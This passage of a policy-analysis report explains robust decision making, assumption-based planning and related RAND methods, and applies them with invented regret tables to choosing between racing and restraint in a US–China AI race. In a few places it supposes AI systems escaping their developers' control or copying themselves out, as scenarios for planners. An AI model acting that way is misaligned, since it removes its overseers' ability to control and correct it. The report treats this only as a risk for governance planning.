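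A model that nobody can validate may still support a good argument. A single plausible run of the model can refute the claim that something could never happen. An analyst can also make every uncertain assumption in favor of the option they are arguing against. If that option still loses, they can reject it without knowing exactly how well it would do.

The original regret table, with a committed racer and a restrained rival, can serve as a very small exploratory model. In it, minimax regret favours restraint over racing when the shared danger c is more than twice the first-mover reward r. Suppose advisers agree only that r is between 8 and 16 and that c is between 35 and 60 (all invented numbers). The combination least favourable to restraint is an r of 16 and a c of 35. Minimax regret favours restraint even then, because 35 is more than twice 16, so the advisers don't need to agree on the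 exact values.

If c might be as low as 20, that argument fails, and racing wins in about 11 per cent of the range of combinations. That figure is not the probability that racing is right, because nobody has shown that the combinations are equally likely. But the advisers now know to investigate whether c is above 32. If it is, restraint wins for every value of r within its range.

Real models have too many inputs for anyone to try every combination. Bankes recommends starting with a coarse model and adding detail only where early runs show that it matters. He accepts that analysts must use judgement to decide which cases to run, so they can still miss a case in which the plan fails. Robust decision making, RAND's later method, builds on this kind of search.

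### Assumption-based planning

Many plans are written documents with no model to run. RAND developed assumption-based planning for such plans while helping the US Army with Army 21, a planning exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating current trends into a likely future, an approach that looked much weaker once the Soviet empire collapsed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start with an existing plan and ask what would have to be true for it to work.

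Planners first list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to it. They read the documents, interview the people who wrote them and ask what each choice assumes. The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind a draft concept for future Army operations, eight of them unstated in the documents, including that American long-range weapons would be effective.

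The next step is to ask which assumptions a plausible event could break within the planning period. To stop experts from extrapolating from the news, the RAND team asked 16 of them to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role in the new world. Before guessing, the experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman. From these questions, the team learned which changes the experts thought could matter and picked out four vulnerable assumptions.

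Planners then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. Shaping actions try to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. Hedging actions prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues give the example of clearing a space indoors in case it rains on a picnic.

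RAND researchers recommend finding hedges by imagining a world in which an assumption has already failed and working out how the organisation would respond. Participants in a US Army workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations kept the peace with regional armies and the US Army had little to do abroad. They redesigned the Army around a combat force of only three to five divisions, with large numbers of reservists for work at home.

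The same steps apply to an AI plan. Suppose the United States plans to keep its lead over China by restricting China's access to advanced chips. The table works through three assumptions that might underlie such a plan. The entries are illustrations, not a summary of American policy.

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China cannot get enough advanced chips | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, or better Chinese chips | A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips | Agree common rules with other chip-making countries | Strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks |
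| Chips decide who leads | More efficient training, or theft of American models | A Chinese model that matches the best American one with far less computing power | Improve security at American laboratories | Draft terms for a mutual slowdown between equals |
| The controls do not make China race | Beijing takes them for a bid for dominance | A single national AGI project in China | Tell Beijing what would lead Washington to relax the controls | Keep a tested channel for crises |

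The third assumption is the easiest to overlook, and it matters most to a government that does not know its rival's type. A conditional cooperator could take the controls as a sign that the United States is racing and respond by racing too, in which case the plan meant to win the race would have helped to cause it.

Another hidden assumption is that China wants the chips Washington withholds. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia's H200 make that doubtful, so relaxing the controls may be worth less in bargaining than American officials expect.

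Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be clear and, where possible, difficult to fake, but good ones are hard to find. A Chinese company could understate how much computing power it used, so outside estimates based on electricity use might be better evidence than its own announcement. The gap between the two countries' best models is easier to observe but ambiguous. If it has shrunk as much as Graylin estimates, the controls could have failed, or the gap might have closed altogether without them. The Army exercise had the same problem, because United Nations intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not clearly show that it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

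No government can take every shaping and hedging action at once, so planners decide which to start now by comparing how much warning the signposts will give with how long each action takes. Suppose they expect 18 months' warning before China catches up. Drafting terms for a slowdown might take six months, so it can wait. If protecting the electricity grid against AI-enabled attacks takes four years, that work has to begin now, even though China may never catch up.

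Assumption-based planning depends on planners imagining how their assumptions could fail. The Army once planned on the assumption that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most likely cause. Dewar and colleagues therefore warn against ruling out unlikely events too early. A more basic limitation is that the method repairs a plan somebody has already chosen. Washington could use it to see how it might lose its lead, but not to judge whether pursuing a lead was wiser than restraint.

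### Preparing for more than one enemy

From the 1960s, the US Defense Department planned its forces around one or two detailed scenarios that officials hoped were demanding enough to cover everything else. Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 RAND study, calls this a trick that worked because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat. After the Cold War, officials kept the method but substituted wars against Iraq and North Korea, assuming larger enemy forces than either country seemed likely to have. Planners then became attached to particular enemies, warning times and orders of battle, although American forces kept being sent on other kinds of missions.

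Capabilities-based planning, which Davis helped to develop, prepares forces for a wide range of adversaries and circumstances within a limited budget. His version starts with a long list of possible conflicts, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to raids on drug lords in Latin America. Planners look for difficult tasks that forces may have to perform in many of these conflicts, then test different combinations of forces on each task under varied conditions.

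Davis's example is the task of stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres using only aircraft and missiles. It varies five things: the invader's speed, how many armoured vehicles it can lose before it halts, how long its air defences last, how many aircraft or equivalent weapons are in place on the first day, and how many vehicles each of them destroys per day. Each takes two values, which gives 32 cases. The defenders do well if the invader advances at 35 kilometres a day, halts after losing 1,000 vehicles and loses its air defences within a day. They do badly if it moves at twice that speed or its air defences survive for five days. Planners can use this kind of exploratory modelling, here with a deliberately small model, to see which improvements would help without predicting which country will invade.

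Some AI preparations suit this approach. A country needs to protect its power stations from AI-enabled attacks whether the attacker is a rival government, a criminal group or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend is a capability of this kind. The choice between racing and restraint fits less well, because its payoff depends on how one particular rival responds.

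### The complaint about priorities

Critics say that capabilities-based planning lets officials avoid deciding which threats matter most. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) calls it intellectually lazy, because planners prepare for a collection of enemy capabilities instead of studying an actual enemy. Andrew Krepinevich, who served on a commission reviewing US defence strategy in 2018, objected that his fellow commissioners had fallen back on it. Holmes (2018), who admired the dissent, reports that Krepinevich found their thinking too global, vague and abstract. Another critic, quoted in *Bad Idea*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, wrote that the approach had "effectively preempted strategy development".

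The essay regards the dispute between threat-based and capabilities-based planning as largely false. Davis says that capabilities-based planning is very much concerned with threats, and objects only to relying on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also faults the older, threat-based method for that reliance.

Davis's procedure also covers the choice between options. In an example with invented scores, a package of small bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters are equally effective overall, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million, so the bombs are clearly the better buy. Few choices are that easy, and the scores depend on how much weight officials give to different kinds of war, to reassuring allies and to managing the forces. Davis says there is no rigorous way to make such trade-offs, and leaves the weights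 to senior leaders.

That answers the charge that the method ignores priorities, but only if leaders set them. The method cannot decide for them which kind of war matters more, and if they refuse to say, every branch of the armed forces can use a long list of possible enemies to argue for its favourite weapons. An AI strategy could go wrong in the same way if "preparing for every kind of rival" were used to justify faster development, more safety research and stricter chip controls all at once, even where one undermines another.

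### What changed in practice

The best story of such planning succeeding comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Peter Schwartz, who worked on scenarios there, described how its planners questioned the assumption that oil prices would stay high. They imagined a Soviet Union that opened to the West and sold more gas to Europe, and named Mikhail Gorbachev as someone who might lead the change. Shell tried to cut the cost of a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues retell the story to illustrate their own steps, though Shell was using its own scenario method. The story is a single success told by an insider, so it is weak evidence of how often such planning succeeds.

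The evidence for assumption-based planning is mostly that people used it. Dewar and colleagues report that Army planners working on doctrine and personnel had adopted it by 1993. They concede that nothing in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and count it a success because planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since planners can find a method useful without making better decisions. RAND's *Assumption Based Planning* now recommends the method to other military branches and to civilian agencies.

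Capabilities-based planning went further into official policy. The Defense Department adopted it in its main defence review of 2001 and reaffirmed it in 2006. Davis says the 2001 review ordered permanent joint headquarters because earlier studies of this kind had found that poor organisation and readiness for joint operations often slowed the response to an invasion. By 2007 the department had reorganised many of its procedures around the approach, but it still had no official definition of it. The services' shares of the budget had also stayed remarkably stable for decades, through very different threats. They would probably have moved more if the new method had led officials to rethink their priorities.

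The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan damaged the approach's reputation. According to *Threats or Capabilities?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they led to its most consequential criticism, which came from advocates of ground forces.

Bureaucratic bargaining also made scenarios less useful to the Pentagon. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how the services and other defence offices negotiate an official set of scenarios. Once they have approved it, nobody wants to add a condition that might make one service's programmes look bad. Officials then plan as if there were no uncertainty outside the approved set, which defeats the purpose of having scenarios. The officials who run American chip controls could similarly resist an AI scenario in which those controls backfire.

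RAND's advice has changed less than one might expect. In a later report, *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, Davis still urged the Pentagon to make more use of simple models and human wargames. Popper found in 2022 that no part of the American national security establishment had a complete system for planning this way.

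## Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) combines exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan against many different futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. Planners repeat these steps until they have a strategy they can accept. According to Lempert (2025) in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the aim is to make better decisions without needing better predictions.

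Most analysts make a forecast and then choose a plan based on it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that people who disagree about the forecast then argue about it instead of about what to do, while people who agree on it become overconfident and choose a plan that works only if the forecast is right. RDM analysts instead start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail.

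### One full cycle

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, and it ignored climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan.

The first step is to frame the problem. Planners list the uncertainties they cannot control, their options, and their measures of success. They also need a model that calculates the result of each option in each future. The water agency was unsure about the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and its own ability to meet its targets. It measured success by cost, including the cost of any shortages.

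Next, analysts run the model. RAND simulated the 2005 plan through 2030 in 200 futures, each with its own set of assumptions. The agency considered the plan to have failed in any future where it cost at least 20 per cent more than in the best-estimate case. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. RAND varied six uncertain quantities, and only a combination of three of them led to high costs: rainfall at least 10 per cent lower, at least 3 per cent less of it soaking into the aquifers, and climate change affecting imports more than the agency expected. If any one of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

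Planners then compare ways to fix the plan. RAND tried six alternatives. One kept the same early investments but had the agency check every five years whether demand exceeded supply by more than a preset limit, and act if it did. That change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Making every early improvement on the list removed almost all of them, but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency settled on regular checks, more recycling and more storage of surplus water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Planners can put the revised plan through the same steps again, adding any new futures they have thought of.

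According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from residents who doubted climate change, because nobody had to agree on a forecast. This is RAND's account of its own method, and the failures were simulated. Still, checking and adjusting alone could have prevented about 90 of the 95 failures the agency avoided, while the extra recycling and storage prevented only about five more.

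### Regret across the runs

RDM analysts often compare strategies by calculating each one's regret in every future. Adding a strategy to the list can change the regrets of the others, as with the preventive strike.

The AI race payoffs are simple enough to work through the procedure by hand. This example keeps the first-mover reward r at 12 and assumes that monitors make no mistakes, so conditional restraint's regret is 3 against a restrained rival and 5 against a committed racer, as before. The shared risk cost c takes five values from 10 to 60. Combining these with two rival types gives ten futures, and testing three strategies in each future takes 30 runs. The table gives each strategy's larger regret across the two rival types. All the numbers are invented.

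| Shared risk cost (c) | Racing | Restraint | Conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 5 |
| 60 | 48 | 12 | 5 |

When c is above 12, racing's largest regret is c − 12. Conditional restraint's largest regret is 5, so racing has the smaller one whenever c is below 17. More generally, racing has the smaller largest regret when c is less than the first-mover reward plus the loss from starting late.

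Across all ten futures, minimax regret selects conditional restraint, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 12 for restraint and 48 for racing. An RDM analyst would also examine the threshold of 17, which is more useful than knowing which strategy won because it shows which fact could change the government's decision.

Planners can also set a pass mark, as the water agency did, and count how often each strategy meets it. Suppose the government will accept a regret of up to 5. Conditional restraint then passes in all ten futures, racing in seven and restraint in five. Lowering the limit to 4 puts racing first, because racing still passes in seven futures, while conditional restraint fails against every committed racer and passes in only four.

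The pass mark has this effect because it doesn't measure the size of a failure. Racing's regret of 48 counts as one failed future, exactly like a regret of 6. Minimax regret has the opposite fault, since it depends only on the worst future and not on how a strategy does in the rest. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of such measures, recommends pass marks where there is a hard limit, as when a city must not run out of water, and regret where planners could err by doing too much as well as too little. Choosing an AI strategy is mostly the second kind of problem, though someone who thinks racing could end in extinction may want a hard limit on that risk.

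### Finding the failures

Anyone can see where a plan fails when there are only three strategies and ten futures, but analysts need statistics when there are thousands of futures and a dozen uncertain quantities. They call this step scenario discovery because it produces a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

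PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice from each side of the box, at the high and low end of each uncertain quantity, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. Then it repeats this with the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a little.

Each box has two scores. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. A good box scores high on both, but tightening a box to raise its density usually lowers its coverage by leaving some failures outside.

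False alarms in the AI race make a good example. Suppose the rival is restrained, but monitors wrongly report a race some of the time. When they are right, conditional restraint falls 3 points short of the best result. When they raise a false alarm, the government races needlessly after a late start and falls c − 7 points short. If f is the chance of a false alarm, the average regret is

3(1 − f) + f(c − 7) = 3 + f(c − 10).

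Let c run from 15 to 60 in steps of 5, and f from 5 to 50 per cent in steps of 5. That gives 100 futures. Count one as a failure if the average regret is above 12, the most that plain restraint could have lost against a committed racer. There are 32 failures. With c at 50, for instance, the strategy passes if f is 20 per cent (a regret of 11) and fails if f is 30 per cent (a regret of 15). Peeling away one value at a time gives these boxes, among others:

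| Futures in the box | Number | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 32 | 100% | 32% |
| c at least 30 | 70 | 32 | 100% | 46% |
| c at least 35, false alarms at least 20% | 42 | 31 | 97% | 74% |
| c at least 35, false alarms at least 25% | 36 | 30 | 94% | 83% |
| c at least 40, false alarms at least 30% | 25 | 24 | 75% | 96% |

The algorithm leaves the choice of box to the analyst, who would probably take the fourth, because the last one has a density 13 points higher but misses a quarter of the failures. An official could remember the fourth box as "a dangerous race and frequent false alarms". As with the water plan, neither condition is enough alone. If racing is only mildly dangerous, a false alarm does little harm, and if false alarms are rare, the government seldom races by mistake.

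Based on that description, the government could require a second, independent source before it switches to racing. Suppose this halves the false alarms but delays the switch, so that starting late loses 7 points instead of 5. Rerunning the 100 futures then gives 10 failures instead of 32. But the government loses more against a committed racer, and racing now has the smaller maximum regret whenever c is below 19 instead of 17 (again with monitors that make no mistakes). The government has to decide whether having fewer needless races justifies a slower response to a real one.

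### What to watch

The results suggest what a government should watch, most importantly whether c is anywhere near 17. Nobody can measure c directly, so planners would have to rely on signposts. They would have reason to lower their estimate of c if independent testers repeatedly found that developers could keep control of systems they had built in a hurry, and to raise it if a developer accidentally lost control of a model for several days.

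The threshold can also move. If followers start copying each new model within weeks, the loss from coming second shrinks, r falls, and restraint of either kind becomes more attractive. If progress starts to compound so that a late start is hard to make up, the loss from starting late grows and the threshold rises.

The false-alarm rate is easier to test. A government could give its analysts satellite images, chip orders and intercepted messages from programmes it knows were not racing, and count how often they report a race. An agency that reported a race in more than a quarter of these exercises would have good reason to seek a second source.

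Signposts for c are more open to biased judgment than the water agency's were. The agency had no reason to want a drought, but some officials and companies want to race and would welcome evidence that racing is safe. People who would gain from a signpost should therefore not judge whether it has appeared.

### Twenty years of air campaigns

The fullest defence example of the method is a RAND study of weapons that aircraft carry. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM, as a proof of concept, to deciding how many of each type to keep in stock. Planners must make this decision without knowing which wars will come, in what order, or how much money they will have.

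The study centred on a model that assigns weapons to targets. The model had to be fast because the researchers ran it so often. They placed it inside a program that generates scenarios, each a twenty-year series of military campaigns, and explored many thousands of them. A stockpile that wins one war may leave too little for the next, and a planner who tests it only against single wars will miss this.

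The researchers started with a broad range of strategies and then analysed others that looked likely to be more robust. They stress-tested these and identified scenarios that exposed their weaknesses. Lempert and colleagues examined one strategy, Big+Deter-Mixed, in a moderate scenario and an extreme one.

They identified a robust strategy, which depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign. In an invented example, a country wants a stock of 1,000 missiles and 4,000 guided bombs, and a war uses up 600 missiles and 1,000 bombs. Its yearly budget buys 200 missiles, 2,000 bombs, or a mixture. If it replaces missiles first, it has 600 missiles and 3,000 bombs a year later. If it splits the money evenly, it has 500 missiles and 4,000 bombs. The target stock is the same in both cases, but the replacement rule changes which weapons the country would have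 if a second war started then.

Much the same is true of conditional restraint. Two governments can begin at the same pace and promise the same response to a racing rival, yet get very different results because one switches after a single report and the other waits for a second. People who debate only whether to race or hold back will miss this difference.

The munitions study also suggested how RDM might fit into the Pentagon's planning and what would make that difficult. It does not show that the method leads to better stockpiles in practice. Testing that would require comparing its recommendations with the munitions used in real campaigns, and twenty-year series of campaigns are rare.

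### Likelihood by the back door

RDM analysts claim to manage without agreed probabilities, but a sceptic can reply that the probabilities are hidden in the ranges they choose. In the false-alarm example, conditional restraint failed in 32 per cent of futures. If the analyst had capped the false-alarm rate at 25 per cent instead of 50, the same strategy in the same world would have failed in 4 of 50 futures, or 8 per cent.

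The best defence is to report the boundary at which a strategy fails rather than the number of futures in which it fails. In that example, conditional restraint fails when f(c − 10) is above 9, whatever range the analyst tries. Advisers can use that result whether they think false alarms are rare or common. But the defence is incomplete, because PRIM's scores depend on which futures the analyst ran, and leaving a future out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

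Forecasters' assumptions can also hide judgements. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a federal guarantee for insurers who offered terrorism cover, and in 2007 it debated whether renewing the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury thought it would. Both had assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and let that compensation range from nothing to full. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and that almost any level of compensation above zero would have reversed the two agencies' answer. RAND still used probabilities, taking a risk company's estimates of the chance of an attack and testing how wrong they would have to be to change the result.

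A model can mislead in ways that testing a range of parameter values won't reveal. The second column of the AI table assumes a restrained rival. If that rival is instead a conditional cooperator, racing's largest regret rises from c − 12 to c, so racing beats conditional restraint only when c is below 5, rather than below 17. Varying c in the original model would not reveal this. Analysts can address the problem by varying the rival's type too, but only among types they have thought of.

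### Which measure of robustness?

A strategy that is robust by one measure may not be by another. McPhail and colleagues tested this on three water systems: the supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood defences on an imaginary Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked the same plan higher when comparing two plans. Two random rankings would agree about half the time.

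Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98 per cent of the pairs of plans for flooding at Lake Como, but on only 46 per cent for Adelaide's water supply, slightly worse than chance. Whether an option counts as "robust" can therefore depend on the criterion used, so it is not enough to call an option robust without naming the criterion.

Robustness measures can disagree because they differ in three ways. They can use raw results, regrets, or passes and failures. They can count every future or only some, such as the worst. And they can combine the results differently, for example by averaging them or measuring their spread. Measures that share these features tend to agree, and all of them agree when one plan is better than another in every future. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures on a European energy problem, recommends using several.

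That advice is easy to follow on the AI payoffs. With perfect monitors, minimax regret switches from racing to conditional restraint when c passes 17. Giving the two rival types equal probability moves the switch to 20. Both measures therefore recommend conditional restraint if c is 30, and a government would have to choose between them only if c were between 17 and 20. Maximin recommends racing at every value of c, for the odd reason that it gives no weight to any danger a country faces whatever it does. A government can reasonably set aside a measure once it understands why the recommendation differs and finds the reason bad.

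### Would ordinary probabilities do as well?

Bayesians suggest the simpler method of spreading the probabilities widely to reflect ignorance, then maximising expected utility as usual. In 2007, Robert Lempert, who helped to develop RDM, and Myles Collins tested something similar by comparing RDM, using a measure based on regret, with expected utility and a precautionary approach. According to McPhail and colleagues, the three gave similar results, though some suited particular audiences and circumstances better.

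Bayesian analysis and minimax regret give similar results on the AI payoffs too. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the two rival types are equally likely and treats all values of c between 10 and 60 as equally likely, for an average of 35. Conditional restraint then has the highest expected payoff, at 48.5, compared with 46.5 for restraint and 41 for racing. Minimax regret gave the same answer, but it took 30 runs rather than one line of arithmetic. The Bayesian would race only if the chance of a committed racer were above 80 per cent.

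RDM's defenders can reply that an adviser who rejects the probabilities has no reason to accept the calculated result, while everyone can use a map of where the answer changes. That is true, but a Bayesian can draw the same map by varying the probabilities, so the two methods differ mostly in the order of work. Expected-utility analysts usually start by asking participants to agree on beliefs, while RDM analysts start by asking what would make the plan fail. Officials who have argued for years about China's intentions might find the second question easier to answer together.

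### Proposals for AI governance

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis that compares racing with restraint. Work from 2026 consists of proposals for applying the idea, mainly to companies and public agencies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot base their rules on one forecast of progress up to 2030. It recommends tracking what AI systems can do, tying controls to conditions and revising the rules repeatedly. This approach resembles RDM's adaptive plans but does not include the simulations.

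*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) directly links RDM to AI safety policies. The leading AI companies publish safety policies that set out which dangerous capabilities will trigger stronger safeguards. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing failures and contain little about what companies and governments would do together after one. For instance, existing policies have no explicit trigger for a case where a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

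The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the participant would do and what resources it had set aside. The public authority running the registry would look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them. Drills and real incidents would supply new scenarios. To discourage empty promises, participants could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

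A filed plan would appeal to a government that does not know its rival's type because it would put the rival's intended responses in writing. Anthropic has already come close to publishing such a plan. According to Mengesha, Anthropic's proposals allow required safeguards to be lowered if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is a company's version of conditional restraint, but Mengesha points out that it only loosens commitments and does nothing to limit the harm.

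Mengesha also describes experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When they did not know the threshold for disaster, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. If governments behave similarly, doubt about the size of c could make the right choice unclear and also make a willing cooperator race because it expects its rival to.

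A registry would be much harder to build between states than between companies. No authority could collect a forfeited bond from the United States or China, and a published trigger could help a rival cheat. If the United States announced that it would start racing once a Chinese training run passed a certain size, China would know how large a run it could do without setting off that response. Mengesha notes that companies already resist fixed triggers partly because vagueness helps them bargain. Governments have the same reason to resist, and would probably share the scenarios long before their answers to them.

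## Stress tests of national AI strategies

Several groups have tested AI strategies against a range of futures, using written scenarios and role-playing exercises instead of thousands of computer runs. Most of this work is American and dates from 2025 and 2026. It covers many more circumstances than the regret tables do, but rarely quantifies the results.

### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, is the closest thing to a regret table. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems for the US government. They argue that people who disagree about AI policy often assume different futures without saying so, and they ask three questions to make those assumptions explicit. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off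 for a long period? Will rivals copy breakthroughs easily, or only slowly and at great cost? Is China racing to the frontier, or focusing on using AI and copying American advances later?

Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table summarises what Sullivan and Feldman suggest about the pace of American development in each.

| | China races | China does not race |
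|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | Consider a new Manhattan Project; mutual restraint is possible but fragile | Develop at a more measured pace; the United States can afford to hold back alone |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Race defensively, adding new protections with each advance | Holding back is more attractive, but China could race in secret |
| **Progress levels off, hard to copy** | Invest steadily in research, below emergency levels | Use a comfortable lead to concentrate on safety and public benefit |
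| **Progress levels off, easy to copy** | Innovate at least as fast as China and compete to spread AI systems abroad | Let expected sales guide investment |

China's choice affects the recommended pace in every row, most of all in the first. But the value of export controls depends on how easily China can catch up more than on that choice. If catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman want to keep the controls, and in the most dangerous world they would tighten them as far as enforcement allows. If catching up is easy because China has its own chips, they think the controls would be essentially useless. Officials could therefore settle much of the argument about chips without agreeing on China's intentions.

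The third question is what China is doing now, which is not the same as its rival type. In the top left cell, a racing China could be a committed racer or a conditional cooperator. Sullivan and Feldman mention both a crash programme and mutual restraint for that cell, and the right choice depends on which type China is. A China that isn't racing is not necessarily a restrained rival either, because Sullivan and Feldman expect it would start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

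A larger gap is that the eight worlds do not vary how dangerous a race would be. Sullivan and Feldman discuss accidents and loss of control in several worlds, and suggest also asking whether superintelligence is beneficial or dangerous once it is clearly within reach. That seems too late, because the choice between racing and restraint in the regret tables depends on the shared risk cost, and a government that waits until superintelligence is close to consider the danger may have lost the chance to slow down.

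### How much to pay for a hedge

Sullivan and Feldman propose that officials first pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and check that each policy makes sense there. Officials then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Finally, they hedge by working out which policies help in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. The government would have a plan ready for each world, the National Security Council would test American policy against all eight, and intelligence agencies would update the odds of each world as evidence came in.

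Choosing a base case, the world officials think most likely, depends on probabilities again, and that world can be much less likely than it sounds. Suppose officials are 60 per cent sure of their answer to each of the three questions, and the answers are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Even if they are 80 per cent sure of each answer, the base case has only a 51 per cent chance. The answers are not really independent, however, since Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing's decision to race to depend partly on how fast AI is advancing and how hard it is to catch up.

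The hedge therefore matters a great deal, but the procedure does not show how much to spend on it. Two of the worlds, with invented payoffs, can illustrate the problem. Copying is hard in both, but in World One superintelligence is possible and China races, while in World Six progress levels off and China does not race.

| | World One | World Six | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 60 (regret 0) | 30 (regret 30) | 30 |
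| **Restraint** | 20 (regret 40) | 60 (regret 0) | 40 |
| **Conditional restraint** | 45 (regret 15) | 55 (regret 5) | 15 |

If World Six is the base case, restraint looks best and conditional restraint is the hedge. Conditional restraint scores 5 points lower than restraint in World Six but 25 points higher in World One. An official who gives World One a 10 per cent chance and wants the highest expected payoff should accept a loss of at most about 2.8 points in World Six for that protection. An official using minimax regret would still choose conditional restraint if the loss were almost 30 points. Both could say they were following Sullivan and Feldman's advice, even though the largest loss they would accept differs about tenfold.

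### Strategies, worlds and outcomes

Sullivan and Feldman describe the states of the world in detail but do not start from a fixed list of strategies. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) do the reverse in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They think plans for AI technology have received far more attention than a national strategy for the upheaval AI will cause. After surveying existing strategy documents, they offer six archetypal strategies to widen the debate and identify several "no-regret" steps that could form the initial foundation of a full strategy.

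A third study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), focuses on outcomes and describes eight futures after AGI arrives. The team drew on assumption-based planning to look for signposts, drafted scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose futures with the largest effects instead of the most likely ones.

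The scenarios differ in whether AGI development is centralised or spread among many actors, and in who gains from it. Centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s" and China in "Authoritarian Advantage". The United States and its adversaries both lose power in "The AGI Coup" and "The Wild Frontier". Development stops in "The Corked Bottle" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

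These futures can help officials notice outcomes they had not considered, but they are a poor test of a strategy because each one already includes the result. Racing will look good in a future where the United States comes out ahead and bad in one where China does, but officials would still not know which future racing makes more likely.

Combining the three studies would give a table of six strategies by eight worlds, and each of its 48 cells could hold one or more outcomes like those Pavel and colleagues describe. Nobody appears to have filled in such a table, and none of the scenario studies appears to calculate regret. RAND does have mathematical models of the AGI race, but Root, like Abraham and colleagues, uses them to find equilibria.

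All these lists also depend on who drew them up. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly interviewed AI experts, so their scenarios may emphasise technology over other influences and share the experts' blind spots. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, starts from a broader set of 25 parameters that could shape AI's development. Even with only two values each, these give more than 33 million combinations, so its researchers had to use judgement as well. A computer could search those combinations for the ones in which a strategy fails, as in robust decision making, but only after someone had modelled how the parameters affect one another.

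Allowing only two answers to each question also hides the point at which the advice changes. In the earlier example with perfect monitors, minimax regret switched from racing to conditional restraint when the shared risk cost passed 17. An analyst who tried only a "safe" value of 10 and a "dangerous" value of 60 would see that the advice depends on the danger, but would not find that threshold. Sullivan and Feldman accept that reality will often lie between their answers and suggest handling this with probabilities.

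### Crisis exercises

RAND has also put officials and experts through simulated AI crises, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. In the American version, participants play the president's senior security advisers. RAND says they work out what a crisis means for national security, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from US intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

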